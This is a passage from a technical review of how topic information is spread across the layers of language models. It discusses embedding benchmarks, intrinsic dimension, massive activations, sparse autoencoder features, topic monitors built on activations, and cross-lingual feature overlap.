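| Sentence similarity | 9 | Rises, dips in the middle, recovers |
| Retrieval | None | Rises, dips in the middle, recovers |
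| Reranking | 4 | Nearly constant |

Rizwan and colleagues found no dip for clustering. The standard procedure uses k-means to assign each text's embedding to the nearest group centre, then compares the resulting groups with the true categories. A slight change in a layer's vectors can move many texts to different groups at once, which makes the curve jagged. The researchers suspect that the data or this procedure explains why clustering differs from the other tasks, but they leave the question open.

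Another possible explanation is that clustering depends on the broad topic of a text, while similarity tasks depend on its details. The middle layers could then lose precision about details without losing the topic. But this wouldn't make the middle layers the best, since clustering continues to improve above them. It also can't account for the classification results, since one of the three classification datasets involves identifying the domain of a request, which is close to a topic.

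The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that the final layer is often not the best, but they disagree on whether the best layer is near the middle or in the last few layers. They have no model in common, and Skean and colleagues' detailed analysis is of Pythia 410M, which is much smaller and older than Gemma 3. One set of tasks also leaves out retrieval, while the other gives less weight to clustering. Running both sets of tasks on the same models, with a separate curve for clustering, would show how much of the disagreement remains.

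### A peak in intrinsic dimension

*Layer by Layer* describes the middle layers as compressed, but another measure, intrinsic dimension, shows an expansion there. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe their positions locally. A curved sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, even though each point on it has three coordinates in space.

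Distances to neighbours are enough to estimate it. If points fill a $d$-dimensional region evenly, the number of neighbours within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$. Let $r_k$ be the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour. To include twice as many neighbours, the distance must grow by a factor of about $2^{1/d}$, so

$$\frac{r_{2k}}{r_k} \approx 2^{1/d}, \qquad d \approx \frac{\log 2}{\log (r_{2k}/r_k)} .$$

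A ratio of 1.41 corresponds to 2 dimensions and a ratio of 1.035 to 20.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, applied a refined version of this estimate to five models of about 7 billion parameters, each with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. For each corpus, they used the last-token vectors of 50,000 sequences. The intrinsic dimension was only in the tens, and it peaked roughly between layers 6 and 20 in four models (relative depth 0.2 to 0.6) and between layers 17 and 23 in the fifth, OPT. When they shuffled the words, the dimension stayed low at every layer, so the peak depends on coherent language.

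Surface information declined through the peak. Probes became worse at recovering a sentence's length and at detecting specific words in it, although word detection improved again afterwards, which agrees with the partial recovery in Rizwan and colleagues' token probes. Accuracy on grammar and plausibility tests, such as detecting two swapped words or an oddly chosen replacement, reached or came close to its maximum within the peak, as did the accuracy of sentiment and toxicity classifiers.

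After the peak, accuracy on these tasks generally stayed about constant up to the last layer. Abstract information therefore first becomes fully readable at the peak and remains so in later layers. If topic behaves like sentiment, it can first be read well in the middle layers, but they have no clear advantage over later ones. The sequences were only 20 tokens long, too short to show much about a document's topic, but repeating the dimension measurements with 128-token sequences in two models gave very similar results.

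Models whose peak begins earlier also tend to predict better. Across the 15 combinations of model and corpus, Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.65 between the layer where the peak begins and the model's average prediction error. They tested only five models, so the correlation could easily reflect other differences between the models.

The same layers can be both compressed and high-dimensional because the two measures describe different sets of vectors. Prompt entropy is computed from the token vectors within one text, while Cheng and colleagues' dimension is computed from the last-token vectors of many texts. The token vectors within each text may share one dominant direction while the texts differ in more ways than in earlier layers. Prompt entropy also depends on the vectors' lengths, so one very long vector can lower it greatly. This matters for the explanation by massive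 activations.

### Small steps through the middle layers

Part of the middle layers' apparent stability may come from how little each of them changes. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) measured the angle between a token's vectors at neighbouring layers of Pythia 410M. The first and last layers turn the vector by nearly 90 degrees. Most layers in between turn it much less, each by about 26 degrees. This holds for 99.6% of tokens. The vectors of the other tokens, mostly the first tokens of documents, hardly change direction in the middle layers.

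The angle per layer is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers in the model. Liu and colleagues infer that most middle layers don't build successive levels of abstraction. They think these layers do similar work and reduce error by averaging, just as the average of several noisy estimates is usually more accurate than a single one. This view is consistent with a fit to about 200 training runs, in which the part of the loss that depends on depth was also roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers.

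An angle of 26 degrees between the vectors at neighbouring layers gives a cosine of 0.9, so almost any property will look steady from one middle layer to the next. Neighbouring updates are only weakly correlated. If each one turns the vector in a new direction, the cosine falls to about $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ after ten layers. In a model twice as deep, with half the angle per layer, the cosine over the same fraction of the depth, now 20 layers, would be about 0.6. A topic direction could therefore seem to persist over more of a deeper model just because each layer turns the vector less.

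However, the topic signal can change even when a layer turns the vector only slightly. To turn a vector by 26 degrees, a layer has to add a perpendicular component nearly half as long as the vector. If the topic signal makes up a tenth of the vector's length, a single middle layer could erase or reverse it. Liu and colleagues measured how far the vectors turn but didn't test for topic, so the claim that the topic signal stays steady through the middle layers still needs direct evidence.

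Neighbourhoods also appear less stable than angles. Cheng and colleagues counted how many later layers keep a text's nearest neighbours close to it. This number dips around the peak in intrinsic dimension. The layers within the peak arrange texts similarly, but later layers arrange them differently. A middle layer can therefore be very similar to the next one and still poorly predict which texts are close together in the layers near the top.

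### One long vector can look like compression

Massive activations are a few values in the residual stream that are far larger than the rest. They usually occur at the first token of a text, often a special marker that is the same for every text. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that they necessarily lower prompt entropy. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the summed squared lengths of all the others. The share $p_1$ of the largest direction then satisfies

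$$p_1 \ge \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R},$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors align with the first token's.

If a text has 100 tokens, and the first vector has length 100 while the others have length 1, then $p_1$ is at least $10{,}000/10{,}099$, or about 0.99. This holds even if none of the other vectors align with the first, and whatever the other 99 tokens contain. In the six models of the main experiment, the first vector grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

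A low entropy can result from either a shared topic or one very long vector. In a text of four tokens, for example, each vector might combine the same topic component, with squared length 3, and an individual component, with squared length 1, that is perpendicular to all the other components. The eigenvalues are then 13, 1, 1 and 1. Four perpendicular vectors with squared lengths 13, 1, 1 and 1 have nothing in common but produce the same eigenvalues, so the entropy is 0.69 in both cases.

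In real models, the long vector seems to cause the drop in entropy. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a correlation of −0.9 between changes in the first vector's length and changes in entropy across layers. When they removed what the first feedforward block of Llama 3 8B adds to the first token, the long vector didn't form, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. Some models form long vectors in several steps, and removing only one step restored part of the entropy.

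The long vector also appears at the same layer of a given model for every input. In Pythia 410M, which Skean and colleagues analysed most closely, it appears at layer 5. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise reports that massive activations arise abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. An entropy drop that starts at the same layer for every text is unlikely to reflect what each text is about.

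The same ablation removed the model's attention sinks. In the intact model, 85 to 100% of the attention heads in the middle layers concentrated on the first token, but none did after the ablation. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that these heads are effectively switched off, because the first token contributes almost nothing to what they pass on. The researchers divide the model's layers into a mixing phase (up to 20% depth), a compressed phase with little exchange between tokens (20 to 85%) and a final phase that refines the output.

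If this is correct, the topic signal could be steady in the middle layers because little new information arrives from other tokens to change it. But some exchange between tokens must continue past 20% depth, because Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that later tokens often still need information from earlier ones halfway through the layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also propose that layers in the compressed phase work best for embedding tasks. That phase covers nearly two thirds of the model and would include peaks at both 50% and 80% depth, so their proposal can't settle the disagreement over the best layer.

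*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) shows that changing how a model normalises its vectors can suppress massive activations while leaving attention sinks in place. Such models could be used to test the compression argument directly. If their middle layers still make the best embeddings without low prompt entropy, compression isn't the reason those layers do best.

Long first-token vectors might cause part of the mid-depth dip. Rizwan and colleagues average over all tokens of a text. If this includes a first token whose vector has length 1,000, that token contributes 20 to the mean vector of a 50-token text, while the other 49 together contribute at most about 1 if their lengths are around 1. All mean-pooled vectors then point in almost the same direction, and differences in meaning have little effect on the distances between them. This is only a guess, and two results make it less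 likely. Massive activations typically cover most of the middle of the stack, not just 40 to 60% of its depth, and clustering also depends on distances but shows no dip. Repeating the tests without the first token would be a simple check.

### Comparisons with brain recordings

Some researchers compare a model's layers with the brain activity of people who read or hear the same text. In studies that record brain activity with fMRI or MEG, the match typically peaks in the middle layers, according to a summary in Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026), *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading*. This holds at least when the model receives more than about 15 words of context. The peak is often taken as a sign that the middle layers hold the most general meaning, but a match can come from anything the layers and the brain activity have in common, including grammar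 and word identity.

Marquardt and colleagues separated word identity from context in their own experiment. One participant read stories and newspaper articles one word at a time for about 51 hours while EEG recorded electrical activity at the scalp. They trained a separate decoder for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B to predict the layer's vector for a word from half a second of EEG. They measured how often the correct word was among the ten candidates closest to the prediction and compared that rate with a random baseline.

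When all candidates came from the same passage, so that only the word itself could help, the gain peaked at 11.8 percentage points in layer 1 and fell to 7.6 in the last layer. To measure the effect of context, the researchers replaced each prediction with the prediction for another word from the same passage, and drew the candidates from many passages. The remaining gain, which must come from recognising the passage, rose from 1.0 point at the embedding layer to 7.2 at the last layer. A second type of decoder, which also used the EEG from earlier words, reached 8 to 9 points by the middle layers and stayed there.

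The researchers ran two checks on the passage result. In the first, a simulated decoder with the same accuracy on words but no information about context produced only about a tenth of the gain, so word recognition can't explain most of it. The second tested whether the result could come from EEG differences between recording sessions that were unrelated to the text. Predictions taken from nearby passages worked about three quarters as well across sessions as within one, so most of the signal seems to depend on the text.

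These results need not contradict the fMRI and MEG studies. Marquardt and colleagues point out that those studies predict a slow or averaged brain signal from the model, while theirs distinguishes individual words and passages. Passage recognition is the more relevant measure for topic, and it does not decline after the middle layers. However, passages differ in characters, vocabulary and style as well as topic, and the data come from a single reader.

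## Sparse autoencoder features at different depths

A text embedding mixes everything a layer holds about a text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits the same kind of vector into separate features, so researchers can look for features that respond to topics such as sport or finance and note which layers have them. But each layer usually needs its own SAE, so if researchers find more topic features at layer 10 than at layer 20, the difference may come from the layers themselves or only from the SAEs.

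Much of the work on SAEs and topics also examines features from only one layer. It can show that these features capture topics, but not whether features from another layer would capture them better.

### The SAE objective as a topic model

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, derive the training objective of an SAE from a topic model. They start from LDA, but in their version topics contribute vectors instead of words, and the document's embedding $D$ is the sum of $N$ contributions and some noise:

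$$D = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n w_n + \varepsilon .$$

For each contribution, the model draws a topic from the document's mixture $\theta$, a direction $w_n$ near that topic's typical direction, and a positive strength $\lambda_n$. The strengths, which LDA does not have, are necessary for a finite set of topics to reach every point in the embedding space.

Three assumptions lead from this model to an SAE. The contributions are extremely numerous and small, all contributions from one topic point in exactly the same direction, and the total strengths of different topics are independent. The embedding then becomes

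$$D = Wa + \varepsilon, \qquad a = s\,\theta ,$$

where the columns of $W$ are the topic directions and $s$ is the total strength. In an SAE, $W$ is the decoder and $a$ is the list of feature activations. The most probable $s$ and $\theta$ for a given embedding are those that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert D - Wa\rVert_2^2 + \beta s + (1-\kappa)\log s + \sum_k (1-\alpha_k)\log\theta_k .$$

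Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $\beta$ determines how quickly large strengths become improbable, and $\kappa$ and $\alpha_k$ describe what the model expects of $s$ and $\theta$ in advance. If $\kappa$ and every $\alpha_k$ equal 1, the last two terms disappear. Activations can't be negative, so $s$ is simply their sum, $\lVert a\rVert_1$. What remains is the standard SAE objective. (An SAE doesn't search for the best $a$ for each text. It trains an encoder to approximate the answer in one step.)

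Suppose that sport is the direction (1, 0), finance is (0, 1), $\sigma^2$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5. A match report that spends some time on the club's bank loan has the embedding (3, 1). The best activations are 0.5 below each coordinate, (2.5, 0.5), which makes the text 83% sport and 17% finance. If the embedding were (3, 0.4), subtracting 0.5 would make the finance activation negative, so it is set to zero and the text counts as pure sport. The penalty on activations therefore understates weak topics and removes the weakest ones.

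The derivation treats the topic shares in an embedding as equal to $\theta$, but they vary randomly around it. The approximation is accurate only when $\kappa$ is large, and the standard objective requires $\kappa = 1$. The derivation therefore gives stronger support to the claim that SAEs and topic models have the same form than to the claim that an SAE correctly estimates how much of each topic a document contains.

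The derivation does not involve layers, or topics in the ordinary sense. It would apply just as well to token vectors from the first layer of a language model, where the "topics" might be word fragments. Girrbach and Akata get themes because they give the SAE one embedding per document, from the encoder Granite-R2. They acknowledge that these embeddings also carry information about sentiment, length and style, which the SAE may also encode.

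Their features make good topics. They trained an SAE with 3,072 features on each of five text collections, learned which words go with each feature, and merged similar features into 50 to 500 topics. A language model then tried to pick out the intruder from six words, five of which came from the same topic. With 50 topics, it succeeded 54% of the time on the SAE topics and 45% on topics from the best of eight other topic models, while guessing would succeed 17% of the time. With 500 topics, the rates were 40% for the SAE topics and 32% for the best alternative.

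### Topic models on one layer or one embedding

Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, build topic models from the features of an ordinary next-token model, Gemma 2 9B. For each document $d$ and feature $i$, they count the tokens at which the feature is strongly active:

$$c_{d,i} = \sum_{t} \mathbb{1}\{f_i(h_t) > q_i\} .$$

The threshold $q_i$ is the 80th percentile of the feature's own nonzero activations, so features with larger values don't automatically count for more. LDA can then treat features as words. Before this step, another language model discards features that seem spurious or irrelevant to topic, such as those for grammar.

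To evaluate the topics, GPT-4.1 read a document and chose between two topic models' descriptions of it. The feature-based models beat their word-based counterparts in 42 of 48 comparisons, with the largest advantage on poems, short stories and brief emotional comments. On Wikipedia articles and summaries of US Congress bills, over 70% of the feature-based topics closely matched topics that LDA found from word counts, but hardly any did on the poems and emotional comments. Zheng and colleagues think that on newsgroup posts the features also capture stylistic qualities, such as argumentation, so the topics are broader than subjects like sport or finance.

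All of these features come from layer 10 of 42, a relative depth of 0.24. This is an early layer, where the three-part claim would not lead us to expect topic information. Zheng and colleagues report that layer 10 gave the most useful features for topic modelling, but they used it throughout, so their results don't show how much worse the other layers are. They also warn that topic quality is sensitive to the choice of layer. The method may favour early layers. Counting features over a whole document averages out differences between tokens, as mean pooling does, and the filter removes many of the word-level features that would otherwise make an early layer a poor source of topics.

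*Beyond Top Words* (Joh and Yu, 2026) describes a similar method, MonoTM. Joh and Yu trained SAEs on the output of llama-embed-nemotron-8b, an embedding model that produces one vector per document, and used the active features in place of words in LDA. They measured how well the topics matched categories that people had assigned to the documents. On 20 Newsgroups, MonoTM had a micro-F1 score of 0.68, compared with 0.58 for the best of six other topic models. On scientific abstracts, it scored 0.58, compared with 0.55. On Reuters news stories, however, MonoTM scored 0.32, below the 0.34 for LDA on plain word counts.

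Sparse autoencoder features represented topics well at a relative depth of 0.24 and at the output of two embedding models. Neither embedding study covers the layers below the output, and the output of a model trained to compare documents isn't equivalent to the last layer of a model trained to predict the next token.

### Topic monitors on the last ten layers

Mallagundla and Patel built topic monitors, called TopicScope, that use several layers at once. They trained the monitors on 10,000 synthetic conversations covering seven topics: enterprise documents, general news, customer service, law, finance, human resources and healthcare. The average response is 675 words long, and most responses move through two to four topics. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the conversations and marked where each topic begins and ends. A quarter of the multi-topic conversations change topic without any connecting phrase,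 so that a monitor can't simply learn to react to phrases like "On a separate note".

The monitors use ten layers, 16 to 25 in Gemma 3 1B and 24 to 33 in Gemma 3 4B. The SAE for each layer has 16,384 features, and a monitor usually receives 150 of them. Mallagundla and Patel chose the 150 by total activation (summation) or by differences between topic averages (the F-statistic), or chose them again at each token (dynamic selection). They also tried group lasso, which trains a linear probe on all features, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

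They also trained monitors on the residual-stream vectors, without an SAE. To test how much a monitor depends on a layer, they set all its inputs from that layer to zero and measured how much its overlap score fell. Overlap is related to the F1 score but stricter. The table gives the range of these drops across three types of monitor.

| Input | Macro-F1, 1B | Macro-F1, 4B | Loss without the most important layer, 1B | Same loss, 4B |
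|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 94.3–96.2 | 87.4–92.4 | 2.7–15.1 | 7.9–32.5 |
| F-statistic | 95.7–96.4 | 95.0–96.4 | 5.7–8.6 | 1.2–5.1 |
| Group lasso | 95.5–96.8 | 94.9–96.3 | 7.2–14.0 | 2.7–9.5 |
| Dynamic | 94.0–97.3 | 92.4–97.1 | 1.4–4.7 | 1.4–2.7 |
| No SAE | 95.9–96.7 | 94.9–97.5 | 1.6–11.4 | 0.4–4.4 |

The monitors without an SAE are about as accurate as the best monitors that use one. This is unsurprising, because the SAE computes its features from the residual-stream vector and can't add information about the topic. The advantage of using SAE features is a smaller monitor. On the 4B model, a monitor that uses a fixed set of SAE features has 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters, while one that uses the full vectors has 7.6 to 20.7 million.

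The monitors seem to recognise each passage by its content. When Mallagundla and Patel replaced a passage with one on the same topic from another conversation, accuracy didn't change. Reordering the passages lowered the accuracy of one type of monitor by up to 5 points, probably because it takes the whole prompt as input and had learned that responses answer questions in order. Another type, which uses only a window of recent tokens, lost at most 1.1 points across all the changes. Enterprise documents and human resources were the hardest topics for the monitors to distinguish from others. A memo about staffing policy and a human resources plan share much of their vocabulary.

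Removing one layer often makes little difference. The most robust monitor without an SAE loses only 0.4 points without its most important layer, so the other nine layers together contain nearly all the topic information it needs. This is consistent with a plateau over the last ten layers, but it doesn't prove that each layer would do equally well alone. Testing that would require a separate monitor for each layer.

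The method of choosing features affects which layers a monitor relies on. With summation, the monitors depend mostly on late layers. With group lasso, all three monitors for the 1B model shift to layer 16, the earliest layer available. Layer 16 is at a relative depth of 0.62, and layers 16 and 17 are the only available layers in the middle third of the model. Because layer 16 is at the edge of the available range, an earlier layer such as 12 or 8 might have been better still. On the 4B model, the earliest available layer is at 0.71, so the experiment can't compare middle layers with late ones.

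The shift to layer 16 is therefore evidence against topic being clearest at the very top, but only weak evidence for it being clearest in the middle layers. The gain in accuracy is also small, with group lasso improving the three 1B monitors by 2.3, 0.1 and 1.2 points over summation.

### Why large activations are misleading

Summation favours features with large or frequent activations, whether or not they distinguish topics. Suppose feature A has an activation of 40 at every token, and feature B has an activation of 10 at finance tokens and 0 elsewhere. If finance is one of seven equally common topics, B's average activation is about 1.4, and A's sum is 28 times B's. A would therefore be selected over B, although only B distinguishes finance from the other topics.

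The F-statistic corrects this. For a feature with activation $x_t$ at token $t$, and $n$ tokens in total, it is

$$F = \frac{\sum_k n_k(\bar x_k - \bar x)^2 / (K-1)}{\sum_k \sum_{t \in k} (x_t - \bar x_k)^2 / (n-K)} ,$$

where $K$ is the number of topics, $n_k$ is the number of tokens on topic $k$, $\bar x_k$ is the feature's average on that topic and $\bar x$ is its overall average. Multiplying all of a feature's activations by ten multiplies the top and bottom by a hundred and leaves $F$ unchanged. Feature A scores close to zero because its average is the same for every topic.

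Summation also takes 150 features from each layer, so it can't simply fill the monitor with late features. The preference for late layers must come from which features it picks within each layer and how the monitor weighs them. Residual vectors grow with depth, and if SAE activations grow with them, late features have more influence at the start of the monitor's training. Probes with a fixed penalty on large weights would then share the same problem. In the 4B model, one summation monitor depends so heavily on layer 29 that it loses 32.5 points without it, while the same type of monitor with features chosen by the F-statistic loses only 1.2 points without its most important layer.

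Activation size also distorts attribution, a common way to estimate which inputs a model relies on. Mallagundla and Patel multiplied each input by the gradient of the correct topic's score and summed the absolute values for each layer. Suppose a late feature has the value 50 at every token and a weight of 0.1 for all seven topics, and a layer 16 feature has the value 2 at finance tokens and a weight of 1 for finance only. At a finance token, the late feature contributes 5 to the finance score and the layer 16 feature contributes 2, so the late layer receives 71% of the attribution. But the monitor identifies the topic from the layer 16 feature alone, because removing the late feature lowers all seven scores by 5 and changes no label.

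For this reason, Mallagundla and Patel rank layers by the effect of removing them. Attribution worked much better for comparing features within a layer, where removing the ten highest-ranked features lowered the score by up to 10.3 points and removing the ten lowest-ranked lowered it by at most 0.16.

Removing layers has its own weakness. If layers 20 and 21 contain the same topic information, removing either one alone won't make the monitor worse, so both will appear unimportant. The test measures how much a layer adds to the other nine, which can be very different from how much topic information it contains.

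### Choosing a layer for every token

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, train a single SAE on vectors from several layers, choosing one layer for each token. Their main model is Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which has 16 layers. They score each layer $l$ at position $t$ by

$$s_{l,t} = h_{l,t} \cdot \nabla_{h_{l,t}} \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) ,$$

a rough estimate of how much the log-probability of the next token would fall if the vector were zero. The SAE receives the vector from the layer with the highest score, which they call the most prediction-relevant layer for that token.

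They then examined 100 features of the trained SAE. GPT-4o sorted the features into four types by the tokens that activate them most, and Zeng and colleagues recorded which layers these tokens' vectors came from. The last row of the table is a baseline that sums their single-layer figures for all tokens.

| Type of feature | Layers 3–5 | Layers 6–8 | Layers 9–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word or word family | 55.1% | 10.1% | 34.8% |
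| A concept expressed by different words | 74.7% | 1.5% | 23.8% |
| A pattern of context or discourse | 75.7% | 22.3% | 2.0% |
| Single tokens, syntax or noise | 25.5% | 34.4% | 40.1% |
| All tokens | 36.6% | 26.1% | 37.3% |

In the table, a feature for the word "free" came entirely from layer 11, and one for comparisons, which responds to words like "than" and "compared", came entirely from layer 3. The table shows nearly the opposite of the usual account, in which features for words and syntax come from the lowest layers and features for concepts and context come from higher ones.

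Zeng and colleagues don't think this refutes the usual account. In their view, that account describes what each layer encodes on average, while their method finds the layer that matters most for one particular prediction. A layer could encode concepts best without being the most relevant layer at the tokens where those concepts occur. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means the table can't support or refute the claim about topic in the middle layers.

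The comparison is also limited because the method could choose only from layers 3 to 11, which leaves out almost all of the late layers. Zeng and colleagues call layers 9 to 11 deep, but these are at relative depths of 0.56 to 0.69, so two of the three are in the middle third of the model.

None of the four types corresponds to topic, either. The closest is the concept that different words express, but one example of this type is a feature for "impose", "imposed" and "enforce". Words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so a model may need hardly any context to recognise this group. The comparison feature also responds to a short list of words, although GPT-4o classified it as a pattern of context. Such features are unsurprising in early layers. A feature that stays active throughout a document would be a better test.

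The percentages also depend on fewer cases than they seem to. Because 87 of the 100 features took all of their strongest tokens from a single layer, dozens of tokens from one feature count as little more than one observation. GPT-4o assigned only 6 of 100 features to the context type in a check of its labels. If the table has a similar mix, one or two features could change the context row completely. The check also compared only how many features people and GPT-4o assigned to each type, so it doesn't show whether they agreed on individual features.

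The score may favour some layers for reasons unrelated to content. Zeng and colleagues normalise the scores across layers to prevent bias from differences in gradient size. But this subtracts the same mean from all of a token's scores and divides them by the same spread, so it can't change which layer scores highest. Llama normalises the residual vector before each block uses it, so multiplying $h_{l,t}$ by a constant changes only its size relative to what later layers add. The score measures whether slightly increasing that relative size would improve the prediction, which is weak evidence of how much topic information the vector contains.

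Other ways to choose the layer give different results. When Zeng and colleagues measured the actual effect of setting a layer's vector to zero, layer 3 had the largest effect for every token, because removing the earliest vector disrupts later computation the most. RouteSAE, an earlier method that learns which layer to use while it trains the SAE, assigned 99.4% of tokens to layer 3, apparently because that layer is the easiest to reconstruct. Removing only what each layer adds to the residual stream spread the choices out again, with 35% in layers 3 to 5, 19% in layers 6 to 8 and 45% in layers 9 to 11.

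The SAE also seems to favour information that helps predict the next token. Replacing the model's vectors with this SAE's reconstructions lowered the next-token loss by 0.20, although reconstructions normally raise it. The part of each vector that the SAE failed to reconstruct was mostly perpendicular to the direction that affects the current prediction, and adding the perpendicular part back raised the loss by 0.33. The SAE may therefore leave out some topic information where the topic makes no difference to the next word.

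### The same kind of SAE at every layer

As a control, Zeng and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE on each of the 16 layers of the same model. The SAEs had the same number of features and the same training data, so this is a cleaner comparison of depths. The table shows every third layer.

| Layer (numbered 0–15) | Increase in loss with reconstructed vectors | Features that pass the activity test | Average similarity of feature directions |
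|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.078 | 2,815 | 0.0223 |
| 3 | 0.070 | 3,074 | 0.0223 |
| 6 | 0.096 | 3,135 | 0.0222 |
| 9 | 0.108 | 2,837 | 0.0212 |
| 12 | 0.146 | 2,848 | 0.0224 |
| 15 | 0.389 | 2,675 | 0.0219 |

Layer 6, at a relative depth of 0.38, has the most features, with 3,135. But layer 7 has 2,871 and layer 8 has 3,039, and these differences between neighbouring layers are about as large as those between the early, middle and late layers, so there is no clear peak. Zeng and colleagues call these features interpretable, but their test requires only that a feature has an activation above 15 in at least four contexts. The test doesn't involve reading the contexts, so a feature that responds to commas could pass as easily as one that responds to finance.

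The geometry of the dictionaries varies even less with depth. The last column gives the average absolute cosine between the directions of different features, where 0 means perpendicular. Random directions in 2,048 dimensions, the size of this model's vectors, would average about 0.0176. The dictionaries average between 0.0212 and 0.0227 at every depth, so they are slightly more redundant than random directions. One layer could still contain a tight cluster of finance features without much effect on this average, because most pairs of features are unrelated.

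The increase in loss is more than five times as large in layer 15 as in layer 3, probably in part because errors in layer 15 go directly into the prediction, while later layers can partly correct errors in layer 3. The larger increase therefore doesn't show that the layer 15 dictionary describes its layer worse. But the same measure is often used to judge whether an SAE is good enough to study, so an SAE for a late layer can look worse just because of its depth.

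### Dictionary size, sparsity and labels

The same SAE settings may not suit all layers equally well. Joh and Yu tested SAEs on their document embeddings, varying the dictionary size from 64 to 20,480 features and the maximum number of active features per document from 4 to 512. Topic accuracy was poor when the dictionary was very large but only a few features could be active per document, and it was best when both numbers increased together.

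Topic accuracy and interpretability were best at different settings. To label a feature, Joh and Yu showed a language model 10 documents with the highest activations, 10 with typical activations and 10 in which the feature was inactive. A second language model, given only the label, predicted whether the feature was active in each of 60 other documents. On 20 Newsgroups, with a dictionary of 2,048 features, allowing 32 active features per document instead of 8 raised the micro-F1 score for topics from 0.56 to 0.66, but reduced the number of features with an F1 score of at least 0.80 on this test from 721 to 282.

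A layer can represent topics better than another layer even if fewer of its features have reliable labels. If researchers count the well-labelled topic features at each depth and find fewer in the middle layers, those layers might contain less topic information, or they might spread it over more features. The second explanation is plausible because Cheng and colleagues found that vectors from different texts vary along the most independent directions in roughly the middle layers. A sparse autoencoder that can use the same number of features at every layer might therefore leave out more in the middle than elsewhere. To compare depths, researchers would need to try several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels at each layer.

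The number of topic features also depends on how finely the dictionary divides topics. A small dictionary might have one feature for sport where a large one has separate features for football, tennis and cycling. Joh and Yu found signs that larger dictionaries with more active features make finer distinctions. Three sport features in one layer may therefore contain the same information about whether a text is about sport as a single feature in another layer.

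Labels are another problem when the features come from token vectors. A label based on the strongest examples may describe only a small part of what activates a feature, as the neuron studies found. Zheng and colleagues used ready-made labels for their Gemma features and list inaccurate labels as a limitation. They also used language model judgements to remove features, so a layer whose features are harder to describe could lose more of its topic features.

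Massive activations can affect both the training of an SAE and the choice of its features. Suppose that the first token of a 512-token text has a vector of length 1,000 and all others have length 1. The first token's squared length is 1,000,000, while the squared lengths of the others add up to 511. If the SAE minimises the ordinary squared error, an error of 1% of the first token's squared length adds about 20 times as much to the loss as ignoring every other token. The SAE would then learn mainly to reconstruct the first token. Zeng and colleagues avoid this by rescaling each token's vector and dividing its error by its squared length.

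Summation has a similar weakness. The conversations of Mallagundla and Patel average 885 tokens. At that length, a feature with an activation of 10,000 at the first token and zero elsewhere has the same total as a feature with an activation of about 11 at every token. In layers where the first token's vector is very long, such a feature could take one of the 150 places although it would carry no information about the topic.

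## Tests of stability: new wording, new language, later tokens, next layer

Accuracy scores mostly measure whether a topic is readable at a layer. Researchers have also tested stability across wordings, languages, tokens and layers, but usually for properties other than topic, and often at only one or two depths.

### One sentence in three languages and two scripts

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) compared SAE features across English, Russian and Serbian versions of 300 sentences. The sentences average about 20 words and come from FLORES+, a collection of professionally translated news, instructional and travel texts. Serbian speakers use both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a program can convert one into the other without losing anything, so Karne could change the script while keeping the language, wording and meaning the same.

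A language model also wrote a paraphrase of every sentence, and native speakers corrected those that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases unchanged, but only 71% of the Serbian ones. The baseline pairs each sentence with one of similar length on an unrelated subject.

Karne ran all these texts through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which SAE features were active at the last token in each of the 62 layers. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of active features for two texts, their Jaccard overlap is

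$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} ,$$

the number of features they share divided by the number that occur in either. Suppose an English sentence activates features for skiing, injury, the past tense and Latin script, and its Russian translation activates features for skiing, injury, the past tense and Cyrillic script. They share three features out of five, so the overlap is 0.6, although three quarters of each set is the same.

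| Texts compared | What differs | Average overlap | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin script | Script | 0.73 | High, then a sharp drop near the output |
| English and an English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 | Roughly flat |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 | High early, declines through the second half |
| English and a Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 | Peaks at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers |

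English sentences and unrelated Russian sentences have an average overlap of 0.13. At layer 31, a text activates about 22 features. If both texts activate 22, an overlap of 0.13 means they share about 5, 0.39 means about 12, and the peak of 0.57 means 16. More than half of the features therefore stay active when script, language and wording all change at once.

The mid-network peak in overlap is some of the best evidence that the middle layers are the most stable, and it doesn't seem to depend on one model or one set of SAEs. Karne found similar curves with a dictionary 16 times larger, and the overlap also peaks mid-network in Llama 3.1 8B, whose SAEs were trained by another team using a different method. Each layer has its own SAE, which makes layers hard to compare, but the unrelated sentences go through the same SAE at each layer, so they provide a partial control.

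### Why shared meaning is weaker evidence for topic

Besides a topic, a sentence and its translation share the same people, places and events, and usually the same tense. The unrelated sentences share these only by accident, so any of them could explain the gap between 0.13 and 0.39. Grammar may contribute too, since Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), whom Karne cites, found that very different languages share features for grammatical concepts.

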